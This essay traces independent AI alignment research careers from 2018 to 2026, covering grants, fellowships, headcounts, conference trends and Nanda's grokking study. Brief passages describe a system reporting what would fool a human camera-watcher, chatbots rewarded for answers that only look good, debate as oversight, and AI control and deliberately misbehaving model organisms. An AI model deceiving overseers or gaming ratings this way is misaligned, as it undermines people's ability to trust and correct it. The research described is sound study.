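# How the independent alignment researcher path changed as the field became empirical

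## Independent researchers and the two kinds of alignment work

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people want. The worry is that a very capable system could end up with aims nobody intended and carry out plans that leave people with less say over their own future. *AI safety technical research*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, uses "the alignment problem" to mean finding a technical way to prevent this. AI safety is a wider field that also deals with deliberate misuse of AI, and most available headcounts and career guides cover AI safety as a whole.

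Unlike most people who do alignment research, an independent alignment researcher isn't employed to do it. They set their own agenda and live on grants, savings or another job. Around 2019, someone could enter the field by working alone on conceptual problems with a small personal grant. By 2026, most of the field ran experiments on AI models, and newcomers usually came in through fellowships that supplied a mentor, an office and money for computing.

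John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), a guide by someone who had worked this way, uses "independent" to mean both self-employed and working without a template, so that the researcher has to work out which problems matter and why a given approach might help. Richard Möhn, who did alignment research alone from Kagoshima in Japan, wrote a *Job description* for himself. Next to "Reports To" Möhn put "nobody", then added in brackets that in a sense it was funders, mentors and people who gave feedback. The duties began with finding questions and judging their significance, which in most research jobs is at least partly a supervisor's work.

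The money can come from a regular job instead of a grant. In a comment under Wentworth's guide, Steven Byrnes described easing into alignment as an intense internet hobby while he had a full-time job and children.

### Other uses of the word "independent"

MATS, a fellowship for new alignment researchers, tells applicants that each fellow will work on an "independent research project". MATS also promises a meeting with a mentor of at least an hour a week, and research managers who track progress and help when a fellow gets stuck. How much of the agenda belongs to the fellow varies a lot. In the autumn 2026 programme some mentors offered wide latitude to choose a topic, while the mentors of a cybersecurity group planned to assign the direction and leave fellows free in how they pursued it. A fellow of that kind does their own project, but is not an independent researcher in Wentworth's sense.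 (MATS calls itself an independent programme too, by which it means that it does not formally belong to the University of California, Berkeley.)

People also use "independent" for organisations outside the AI companies. 80,000 Hours lists "independent nonprofits" as a place to work, next to companies and universities. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a grant of about £5.6 million to The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project. "Outside organisations" is a clearer name for such research groups, since their staff have employers, salaries and usually managers. Mixing up the meanings can mislead, because funding for "independent research" might grow by tens of millions of pounds without making it easier for a person working at home to get a year's living costs.

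### Conceptual and empirical research

Conceptual research uses argument, definition and mathematics, while empirical research uses experiments on AI models. 80,000 Hours treats these as the ends of a spectrum and calls the conceptual end "theoretical".

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, sets out a well-known conceptual problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the predicted video looks fine, but the system's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train the system to use that information when it answers the question "is the diamond still there?" People can grade the training answers only in cases they understand, and in those cases a system that reports what it has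 worked out scores the same as one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two differ only when the camera has fooled the person, which is when the answer matters. Researchers work on the problem by proposing a training method and then looking for a case in which it would fail. 80,000 Hours suggests this as an exercise for newcomers, who would spend perhaps 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic and then as many again trying to come up with ideas.

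For an empirical example, take an exercise from Neel Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what goes on inside AI models.) The learner has one language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, feeds them to GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, and records the activations, the numbers that the model computes in a middle layer. Subtracting the averages gives a direction:

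$$v = \text{mean activation (happy)} - \text{mean activation (sad)}$$

The learner then adds *v* to the model's activations while the model writes new text, and has another language model rate how happy the text seems. If the ratings go up, the direction has a causal effect on the tone of the output. If they don't, the learner quickly finds out that the idea or the code is wrong.

Adam Shimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) argued for discussing these clusters separately because their methods, standards of evidence and practical needs differ so much. Shimi used "applied" for work that tests ideas by experiment or adapts existing fields to alignment. The labels describe pieces of research, so one person can do both kinds. Shimi listed one essay by Byrnes as conceptual and another as applied. Shimi also thought that alignment needed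 both, with applied work to produce a working system and conceptual work to explain what to watch out for.

For a person working alone, the needs compare roughly like this:

| | Conceptual research | Empirical research |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Often months of reading and writing before there is an agenda to fund | Days for a first small experiment, months for a paper |
| Feedback | Almost all of it from other people | Some from the experiment, the rest from other people |
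| Code | Little or none | Constant |
| Computing power | None to speak of | Little for small models, a great deal for large training runs |
| Access to models | None | Small models are free to download; the internals of the strongest commercial models are mostly closed to outsiders |

Researchers doing either kind of work need feedback from other people. Conceptual researchers could not easily get it through academic channels because, as Shimi complained in 2021, machine learning conferences and journals almost never published their work. They posted on internet forums instead. According to Wentworth, experienced researchers there ignored most posts they found unpromising, but were much more likely to respond to a direct request. Empirical researchers get feedback from their experiments, but only on the questions they chose to test. Nanda, who supervises many newcomers, was surprised by how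 much a weekly meeting could help, partly because a mentor can press a researcher to drop a direction that isn't working.

The two kinds of alignment work differ in cost because they need different amounts of computing power. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Möhn put the cost of working alone at $5,000 a month, including social insurance and savings for periods without a grant. MATS paid its autumn 2026 fellows the same amount and gave each of them a compute budget of another $8,000 a month for renting processors or paying to use AI models. Not every experiment costs that much. Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, partly because it needs little computing. But empirical researchers without such a budget have to raise the money or pick questions they can study with small models.

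### Funders, fellowships and companies

For most of this period, solo researchers seeking funding would naturally apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants, many of them to individuals. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking body that grew out of effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources. According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and the announcement of its closing in August 2026, totaling just under $35 million. The average grant was about $42,000, or eight months at Möhn's rate.

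Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is far larger. It says it has directed more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Much of its work is with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Individuals can apply to its *Career Development and Transition Funding* programme, which pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and similar activities. A career transition grant lets a person retrain for work on AI risk before they can produce research. Someone living on one may well work alone, but they are more a student than an independent researcher, so any tally of support for individuals should count the two groups separately.

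MATS began in late 2021 and pairs fellows with experienced mentors for about ten to twelve weeks. Selected fellows can then continue for some months more. Many mentors work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These labs employ their own alignment researchers and control access to the models that many empirical researchers most want to study.

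### Viable and recommended

Has working alone become less viable, or have people just stopped recommending it? The evidence for one is poor evidence for the other.

Working alone is viable if a person can get enough money to continue and can produce work that others find useful. Showing that the money has become harder to get would require yearly figures from each funder on how many individuals applied, how many received a grant, how much they got and whether they got a second one. Individual cases are not enough to show this. Even in the years when solo work was supposedly at its most open, Möhn, who had nine months of funding from Christiano between January 2019 and January 2020, was rejected by the LTFF and one other fund and left the field in March 2020.

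Usefulness is harder to measure because it is difficult to find similar people inside a programme or organisation whose output could be compared with that of solo researchers. Marius Hobbhahn's *Some advice on independent research* (2022) describes an apparent paradox in which institutions want to hire anyone who can set a good agenda and carry it out, while anyone who can't do this yet will probably do weak work alone. If organisations hire the strongest solo researchers every year, those who remain will look less productive on average, even if working alone doesn't harm anyone's research. Hobbhahn still saw good reasons to work alone, for instance when no organisation works on the topic, when a doctoral student wants a side project, or when somebody doesn't want a full-time job.

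Advisers and funders publish their recommendations, so these are much easier to document. The best evidence is dated advice to the same kind of reader, ideally from the same adviser some years apart. A funder's calls for applications are also evidence of what it recommends, but its rejections are mostly evidence about viability.

Advice can turn against solo work because a better option has appeared, even if solo work has become no harder. Hobbhahn defended independent research, but in the same essay called joining a programme "almost surely better" than working alone, provided the interests overlap. Advice also has to suit the typical reader. 80,000 Hours writes that trying to learn independently can be a great idea for some people but is fairly tough for many, since there is less structure and mentorship. Both claims can stay true for decades, and advice written for most readers will sound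 discouraging to the people who would do well on their own.

The reverse can happen too, because old advice stays online. Wentworth's guide names the LTFF as the best grantmaker for this sort of work and doesn't mention the fund's closing. The closing is also weaker evidence against the viability of independent research than it looks. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, points out in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that few others made grants in AI safety in 2017, whereas several funders now run large programmes, including for career transitions. EA Funds also launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications from individuals. Whether total funding for independent researchers rose or fell depends on all of these changes.

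*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts technical AI safety at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. In a field that has doubled, the number of solo researchers falls only if their share drops by more than half. Suppose, for illustration, that they made up 20% of the field in 2022 and 15% in 2025. Their number would have risen from 60 to 90, even though the path would have seemed to people in the field to be disappearing.

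The real figures are hard to establish. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the 2022 count behind the earlier of those totals, counted researchers organisation by organisation and needed a separate estimate for independent researchers, who don't appear on any staff page. Even organisations were hard to count. In the discussion under that count, the estimate for one research group fell from 10 people to 4, and a reader noticed that someone listed on one institute's page had already been counted at another. The count also included only people who worked on AI safety full time, so it would have missed anyone doing alignment research in the evenings after another job, as Byrnes once did.

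## 2018 to 2021: Working alone on conceptual problems with small grants

Around 2019 the alignment field was small enough to rely on forum posts for sharing ideas. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest...*, a 2019 discussion of the LTFF's grants, one contributor estimated that the research community had fewer than 100 people. The contributor argued that moderate effort on a post was still enough to get an idea across, because such a young field had few specialists with background that others lacked. Researchers posted on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for alignment research.

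### From first post to second grant

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth describes the path a newcomer took. They first read what others had written, partly to avoid strategies that had already failed and partly to learn enough jargon to explain their own ideas. They could ask questions in the comments and often got an answer. Then they posted their own ideas, took in the feedback, and applied to the LTFF with the posts as evidence. If they got the grant, they lived on it for some months or a year and then applied again.

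Wentworth was already writing on LessWrong when he quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018. Over the next year he tried a few different things and went to a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley known for conceptual research. He got his first grant, of $30,000, in November 2019. Oliver Habryka (2019), an LTFF manager who also worked on LessWrong, wrote that one of the main reasons for the grant was that several top researchers had left substantial comments on Wentworth's posts. Wentworth also had strong testimonials.

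The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report records another $35,000 for Wentworth. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, thought researchers with a record of good work should get "a sort of tenure" so that they could follow ideas that other people didn't find exciting. The fund's *December 2021* (2021) report recommends $50,000 more, as six months' salary for open-ended research. Over two years, Wentworth's funding had gone from $30,000 for a specific project to a rate of $100,000 a year for research of his own choosing.

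Most grantees couldn't expect this. When a reader asked in 2020 why so few individuals had received a second or third grant, Adam Gleave, another manager, replied that the fund was happy to renew if someone had made strong progress. But many of its grants to individuals paid for a career transition or a one-off project, and most of these would not be renewed. The bar for renewal was also higher, since the fund deliberately took chances on first grants and didn't want to renew the ones that had failed.

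Living on a grant also brought paperwork, and the amount depended on the country. Byrnes calculated that self-employment gave researchers in the United States a slight tax advantage. In France, Shimi found that self-employment made it hard to rent a flat or get a loan, so Shimi had a nonprofit handle the grant and provide a proper contract. A few "virtual institutes" offered similar services to researchers in any field.

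### Why the research suited people working alone

Wentworth called alignment "preparadigmatic", meaning that researchers had no shared methods and didn't agree on how to frame the problem. He compared it to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. An employer in such a field has few settled methods to teach, and may commit new staff to an approach that turns out to be wrong. Wentworth thought alignment needed people to come up with new approaches, and that this would be easier if they weren't tied to an existing agenda. However, they had to spend much of their time explaining themselves to people who framed everything differently.

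The research also needed almost no equipment. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Daniel Filan interviewed Wentworth about when it makes sense to describe a system as having goals, a question Wentworth had studied through bacteria and financial markets. Certain theorems seem to show that if nobody can extract free money from a system that trades, the system must act as if it maximises a utility function, a single consistent scoring of outcomes. But Wentworth came across a result in economics showing that an ideal market has no utility function, even though nobody can extract free money from it.

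A market's preferences can depend on its history because prices depend on who holds the wealth. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. If the trades along the way enriched people who favor Apple, the market might now swap one Apple share for two Google shares. If they enriched other people, it might swap them one for one. The preferences differ even though the total holdings are the same. Wentworth concluded that the theorems needed revising because they rested on an unstated assumption that preferences don't depend on history. The work took wide reading and some mathematics, and could be done at home with a laptop.

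Jobs were scarce too. Linda Linsefors, who was helping to organise support for independent researchers, pointed out in 2020 that even entry-level positions in AI safety were very competitive, so a rejection was weak evidence that someone would have done the job badly. Gleave estimated that most organisations in the field could grow by only 10 to 30% a year and still supervise everyone properly. At 10%, an organisation takes more than seven years to double.

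### Wentworth's advice

Wentworth wrote the guide in late 2021, at what now looks like a high point for independent alignment researchers. He was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 that year. He spent about a day on each grant application and usually heard back in about a month, but he had first spent months reading, choosing a strategy and posting about it. He guessed that someone with his 2018 background who aimed to do alignment research from the start would need a few months before applying.

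He thought the most common mistake among newcomers was to have no idea what the main obstacles in alignment were or how their work would help. As a remedy he recommended the "Hamming Questions", after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask chemists at Bell Labs about the important problems in their field and then why they weren't working on them. (They soon stopped eating lunch with him.) Wentworth's version asks:

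- What are the most important problems in alignment?
- How are you going to solve them?

Wentworth guessed that a large majority of applicants who could answer both questions clearly got money. He also relayed Habryka's view that applicants could convince the LTFF in three ways. They could write an application that showed a real understanding of the problem, which was rare, have a reference from somebody the managers trusted, or point to material online that showed the same understanding. Wentworth expected most newcomers to take the last route. Habryka wished that applicants would write as if they were emailing someone about their plans, instead of addressing the general public.

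Wentworth also told readers to use knowledge that others in the field lacked, because somebody had probably already thought of any idea that needed only programming, some machine learning and the blogs everyone else read. He drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

Wentworth's advice was for people with roughly graduate-level technical skills, though not necessarily a degree, who would enjoy having no template to follow. He suggested that students spend more time building a broad background, perhaps with a grant for a summer project to test themselves. People who wanted more direction could find a mentor or join an organisation. He especially hoped to attract somewhat older people, such as postgraduates and adjunct professors, and told them they could probably earn more in alignment than in their current jobs.

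Wentworth's description of the path may not be fully reliable. He knew some of the people who made the grants, but he had succeeded at every stage himself, and he warned that his account of the LTFF was speculative. The fund's records partly support him. In November 2020 it gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to work on a mathematical theory of alignment (Long-Term Future Fund, *November 2020*, 2020). Kosoy had written dozens of posts and hundreds of comments on the Alignment Forum, but Habryka didn't fully understand the agenda and relied mainly on references from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and other independent researchers. Daniel Demski, who received $30,000 in the same round as Wentworth's first grant, had attended MIRI's summer programme twice. So all three had the backing of established researchers as well as their own ideas.

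It is also unclear how many people used the online route in its early years. In the 2019 discussion of the LTFF's grants, a reader noticed that most of the independent AI safety researchers funded in the previous two rounds had little or no online presence. The reader would rather have funded people who wrote good posts, such as Wentworth and Byrnes. A fund manager agreed, but said few such people applied. Some of the grantees had come through another manager's networking. One active forum contributor said the fund had turned down an earlier, half-hearted application they made when they had no public posts or references. They suspected that people who posted online were often rather isolated and so had few references.

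### Replies from readers

Most comments under the guide were enthusiastic, but several readers added warnings. One, who admitted to having once longed for the life of an independent researcher, worried that the image of it would attract people who might lack the savings to take the risk or might give up a good career for it. Another reader had just quit their job with about three years of savings and planned to try independent research for eight weeks. Wentworth thought this was too short and suggested 12 to 16.

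A third reader argued for academia. They thought alignment researchers should try to turn their subject into a normal field with technical problems and measurable progress, and risked spending too long on research agendas. They added that people working alone would take longer to do anything good, because intuitions develop slowly and "supervision makes everything so much easier". Since alignment had few supervisors, they suggested finding a good one in a neighbouring field who was happy for a student to work on alignment. But a seventh-year doctoral student thought only the first couple of years of a doctorate served as preparation, and regretted being stuck with a thesis that had little to do with alignment. Wentworth joked that dropping out of a doctorate was among the field's most widely recognised credentials.

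The longest account of a different route came from Byrnes, a physicist in Boston who took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019, at first hoping only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. Byrnes's first project was an introductory talk, given to one audience and offered unsuccessfully to a second. Byrnes then had some original ideas, which turned out to be bad, and after that blogged about different ones for around a year.

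Byrnes began looking for full-time funding in June 2020, because joining an organisation would have meant moving to another city. The LTFF rejected the application and explained exactly what was missing, but Byrnes had little spare time to fix it. Meanwhile, the application circulated among other funders, and a few months later one of them offered a grant. Byrnes announced on LessWrong that it would fund a year of full-time research on what the workings of the human brain might mean for AI safety. The announcement included thanks to Beth Barnes and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes.

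Byrnes avoided most of the financial danger that the first reader had worried about by keeping his job until he had another income ready. This took nearly two years of his spare time, and depended on having a job that left him enough of it. His case also shows that independent researchers didn't rely entirely on the LTFF. Barnes was funding several of them, and Christiano had earlier paid for Möhn's nine months. But there were few such funders, and a newcomer would have had trouble finding them.

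### How much money there was

The LTFF was tiny by later standards. In 2019 and 2020 a handful of volunteers with other jobs ran it in three rounds a year, each with roughly 50 applications and an average of about $450,000 to give away. In 2020 it received 211 applications and funded 34, or about one in six. Its published reports, including the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) and Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), give these totals:

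| Round | Total | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $875,150 | 21 | $41,700 |
| August 2019 | $415,697 | 13 | $32,000 |
| November 2019 | $466,000 | 15 | $31,100 |
| November 2020 | about $505,000 | 11 | $46,000 |
| Spring 2021 | $1,650,795 | 27 | $61,100 |

The 2019 rounds come out well above $450,000 on average, mostly because an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived during the April round.

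Only a small part of this went to independent alignment researchers. The November 2019 grantees included a therapist, a novelist, a note-taking company and a parliamentary group. Wentworth and Demski received $60,000 between them, 13% of the total. The share rises to $113,000, or 24%, if we include a mathematician moving into AI safety and a solo project guided by an outside researcher. At this scale, a few managers' decisions about two or three people could affect whether the path looked open.

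The small fund still mattered because few others would make such grants. Habryka said in 2020 that Open Philanthropy rarely gave less than about $300,000, and that many donors avoided funding individuals because gifts to them weren't tax-deductible. Habryka thought that without the LTFF there would be a large funding gap for people trying out new projects. By late 2021 money was easier to find. Wentworth wrote that the fund complained of too few good projects. He thought there was enough money to support research even when the funder considered its premises plausible but probably wrong.

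### Doubts among the fund's own managers

A year before Wentworth's guide appeared, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) disagreed in a public question session, *Ask Us Anything!*, about whether working alone was a good idea. Gleave, a doctoral student in technical AI safety at Berkeley whom the fund had appointed earlier that year, found it hard to see people doing great work independently. Before funding anyone for the long term, Gleave wanted a compelling case that no organisation would be a good home for them. A manager, apparently Gleave again, guessed that most independent researchers were less productive than they would have been in an organisation, and so set a somewhat higher bar for them.

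Other managers disagreed. Some thought independent researchers were more productive, because universities and companies rewarded the wrong things. Habryka compared grants to individuals with the way academic funding often works, and thought they made sense in a field where many people should explore different directions. Nobody offered data, and the manager who made the guess about productivity gave it as an example of a question the fund could use some research on.

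Linsefors challenged Gleave on another point, arguing that if there weren't enough jobs, comparing a solo researcher with the same person in an organisation was irrelevant for most applicants. Asya Bergal, another manager, agreed, and gave this as one reason to be excited about independent work. Gleave largely agreed too, and was happy to offer what amounted to "bridge" funding for people who weren't quite ready to be hired but probably would be within a few years. They would use the time to build a record that made them less risky to hire.

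Gleave still thought it would be a mistake for a large part of the field to work independently in the long term, because an organisation's structure and mentorship were worth so much. Gleave added that flourishing communities of independent researchers might change this, but that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum weren't yet a good enough substitute for an organisation. Linsefors replied that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had had no mentors in the subject, and that an organisation was just a collaboration between independent researchers that had become permanent. The founders are weaker evidence than Linsefors suggested, since people who start lasting organisations are unlikely to be typical of those who try to work alone.

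Gleave also predicted that if organisations kept growing at 10 to 30% a year, they would expand faster than the supply of new people, most likely in three to seven years, and the share of the fund's grants going to individuals would fall. On this view, solo work would become less important because more jobs would be available, whatever kind of research people were doing.

The spring 2021 grants show what a higher bar meant in practice. Gleave recommended $60,000 for Shimi to work independently for a year, after explaining that it is "hard to be a productive researcher in isolation". Shimi had a completed doctorate, received about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Hubinger, and wanted to join an organisation once the pandemic eased and jobs were easier to find. In the same Long-Term Future Fund report, a write-up of a third grant to Tegan McCaslin, who studied AI forecasting, warned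 of three dangers in long-term solo work: research can drift away from what the field needs, feedback is scarce, and good results may go unnoticed because no organisation circulates them. McCaslin had avoided the first danger but was getting less attention than the work deserved, so the write-up suggested posting more unfinished work. None of these concerns involved experiments or computing power, and Hobbhahn raised similar ones in 2022.

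Gleave's remark about a high bar led to another argument. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the LTFF was harder on independent researchers than on graduate students. The critic argued that a doctorate could also waste talent and make people miserable, and took five to ten times as long, so the fund should have been five to ten times as hesitant to pay for one. A fund manager answered that risk doesn't grow in proportion to time, because many people leave a doctorate that isn't working. The manager was even more reluctant to recommend graduate school than independent research, and believed that the fund supported fewer graduate students than independent researchers, but hadn't counted.

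The largest individual grants went to doctoral students. Amon Elders received $250,000 in spring 2021 and Richard Ngo up to $150,000 in November 2020, while Kosoy received $100,000 and Shimi $60,000. Per year, the gap was smaller or absent. Ngo's grant covered three years, including tuition, so it came to at most $50,000 a year. But Ngo could plan for three years, while Shimi had funding for one year and Wentworth, even at the end of 2021, for six months.

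## 2022 to 2023: Experiments become the main form of alignment research

When Wentworth wrote his guide in 2021, most conceptual researchers were reasoning about AI systems that nobody had built. Neel Nanda, who graduated in mathematics from Cambridge in 2020, recalled in a 2023 interview (The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*) that he had long seen alignment as something abstract that might matter in 100 years, and thought people could only prove useless theorems about it in the meantime. By 2023, language models could follow instructions and argue a case, so researchers could test some of their ideas on working systems.

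Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down and making the approved kind of answer more likely. This can reward answers that only look good, like the photograph in front of the camera in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A proposed remedy is debate, an oversight method in which two models argue and a person decides which made the better case. When models were weak, researchers could do little more than discuss whether the truth would tend to win. With a good enough language model, they can test this by choosing questions whose answers they know, finding judges who don't know them, and counting how often the judges pick the right answer.

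The change was more gradual than this may suggest. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 dataset of 323 events since 2005, calls the usual story about language models "too tidy", because shifts in money and research attention usually came years apart. Experiments on AI safety also predate chatbots. From 2020 to 2022, the most common safety topic at the big machine learning conferences was adversarial robustness, the study of whether deliberately altered inputs can fool a model.

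### Safety papers at conferences

The three largest of these conferences are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Together they accepted the following numbers of papers:

| Year | On AI safety | On all topics | Safety as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
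| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The steepest rise came in 2024. Since a paper usually appears some months after its experiments, much of that work probably dates from 2023.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, used the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 papers to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics. The borders between the classes are fuzzy, and the people who ran the count adjusted the model's instructions until the results matched their own idea of safety. The trend is more reliable than any single figure because the same model classified the papers from every year. But it saw only titles and abstracts, and researchers may have become keener to mention safety there. *You should go to ML conferences*,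 a forum post, notes that safety concerns are part of the stated motivation for hundreds of papers.

A broader definition of safety research gives higher numbers. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* finds that safety makes up about 2% of all AI research and that safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, so the field was already growing fast before the jump at the conferences.

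Conceptual research did not necessarily shrink, though little of it appeared at conferences. Only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers were about agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are, while 657 were about interpretability. But conferences had hardly ever accepted conceptual work, as Shimi complained in 2021. Conceptual researchers mostly posted on forums, which were also growing. By another count, new Alignment Forum posts and preprints together rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, and the number of posts grew much faster than the number of preprints.

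The conference papers also leave out a lot of experimental work, since much safety research came out only as preprints, workshop papers or blog posts. The classifier found only nine papers on AI control, which tests safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its users, and five on model organisms, models researchers deliberately train to misbehave.

The growth also came mostly from people outside the alignment community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation, programme or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 with available text in 2026. Over the whole period, Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers and the LTFF in only 10. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the organisations involved, but the LTFF's grantees evidently didn't publish much at these conferences. The table is therefore good evidence that machine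 learning researchers took up safety, but it provides little evidence about what happened to people working alone.

### Headcounts of researchers

Stephen McAleese counted about 300 people in technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. He counted independent researchers so differently each time that the two figures can't show whether this group grew or shrank.

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the 2022 total at 277 researchers, with a range from 99 to 558. The largest category was "Other", with 80 people and a range from 15 to 150. For this category, McAleese counted people who had posted on the Alignment Forum over about six months and didn't work at a listed organisation. This group included independent researchers such as Wentworth, but also fellows of MATS and a similar programme called Refine, and students such as Hobbhahn. On these figures,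 independent researchers made up at most 29% of the field, and probably a good deal less.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has no row for independent researchers. McAleese listed 70 organisations and estimated the staff of each from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, for a total of 604 people at the 67 that were still active. Several entries are named after an academic and count a whole research group. Only two people, Roman Yampolskiy and Byrnes, are each counted as an organisation of one. The total excludes anyone else who worked alone under their own name in 2025.

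Without the "Other" row, the 2022 count is 197 people, and the number working at organisations tripled instead of doubling. Part of this increase comes from better counting. McAleese's later dataset has more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the earlier one had fewer than 50, partly because he had found more organisations and partly because he had changed his model. A reader pointed out that if later revisions were as large, the 2025 figure might be 50 to 100% too low. McAleese agreed to add several organisations that another reader had found missing.

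The 2025 list is stronger evidence than the conference papers that conceptual research lost ground, at least within organisations. McAleese marks MIRI's technical research as closed in 2024. The three active groups listed under agent foundations had eight people in total, while those under interpretability had 122, including all 40 researchers counted at Anthropic. But conceptual research is the easiest kind to do alone, so a list of organisations will understate it more than other kinds.

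### How a small network learned to add

Nanda's 2022 study of grokking shows what an interpretability project involves. He had left Anthropic a few months earlier and was trying out independent research, as he wrote in his blog post *Interlude*. OpenAI researchers had discovered grokking when they trained a network on a small arithmetic task. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on all others. Much later, with no new data, it abruptly began to get the others right, and nobody had a good explanation for why.

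In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) study a network trained to add on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 makes 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network trained on 30% of them, about 3,800, and went over these 40,000 times. It soon got them all right, but did badly on the rest until around the 10,000th pass, when its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%.

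Nanda told The Inside View that he works in three ways. He explores by plotting whatever might be informative, he runs experiments that should succeed if his guess is right, and he tries to disprove it. He found exploring the most productive. In this case, the early plots showed activity inside the network rising and falling in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Tom Lieberum, another independent researcher, had built a minimal version of the experiment and noticed the pattern.

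The waves suggested that the network was treating numbers as angles. Nanda worked out that it did roughly this:

1. It turns each number *a* into the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets the frequency.
2. It adds the two angles with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score, adding up the results for several frequencies:

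$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Here the α's are weights. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. Because angles repeat after a full circle, the network needs no separate step to make the numbers wrap around as they do on a clock.

The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

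Nanda then checked whether the network worked like this, using several tests that could have shown the idea was wrong. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, showed that the input layer made noticeable use of only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used 5 of those. Five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. In the most convincing tests, Nanda removed frequencies from the output. Removing any of the five made the errors much worse, while removing any of the others did no harm. Keeping only those five reduced the network's error score by 70%.

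Knowing the method also let Nanda look for it during training. He measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples without them. The network memorised its training examples until about pass 1,400. From then until about pass 9,400, its visible performance barely changed while it gradually built the trigonometric method. Training penalised large weights, and the new method needed smaller ones than memorising did, so the network dropped the memorised answers between passes 9,400 and 14,000. Its performance on new sums didn't jump until then.

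This matters for alignment because people worry that large models could acquire dangerous abilities without warning. In this network, at least, an abrupt change followed a long, measurable build-up. But Nanda could define the measures only after he understood the finished network. They work only for this task, and they don't predict when the change will come.

Nanda's work took mostly his own time and very little computing power. *Grokking on modular addition*, a rerun with the same number of training examples and passes, took about 21 minutes on a single L4 graphics processor and would take roughly three hours on an ordinary one. Nanda had to train more than one network, but his original write-up from August 2022, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, recommended the topic to newcomers partly because it was easy to do in a Colab notebook, which runs code in a web browser.

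Other researchers are still extending the result. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), networks with different training settings can learn different methods for the same sums, so Nanda's explanation doesn't necessarily apply even to a similar network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, shows that a network trained on multiplication converts it into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. Earlier researchers had concluded that the network used a less interpretable method because they found a mess of frequencies, which the paper shows came from splitting the pattern into the wrong kind of waves.

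### How far Nanda worked alone

The August 2022 write-up was Nanda's own project, but the published paper had five authors. Nanda made the main discoveries. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at Berkeley, checked whether they held for other small networks and did almost all the work of fitting the paper to academic conventions, which Nanda found tedious. The acknowledgements list more than 30 people who gave feedback, including Wentworth. Gleave, who had doubted in 2020 that people could do great work independently, helped substantially with editing.

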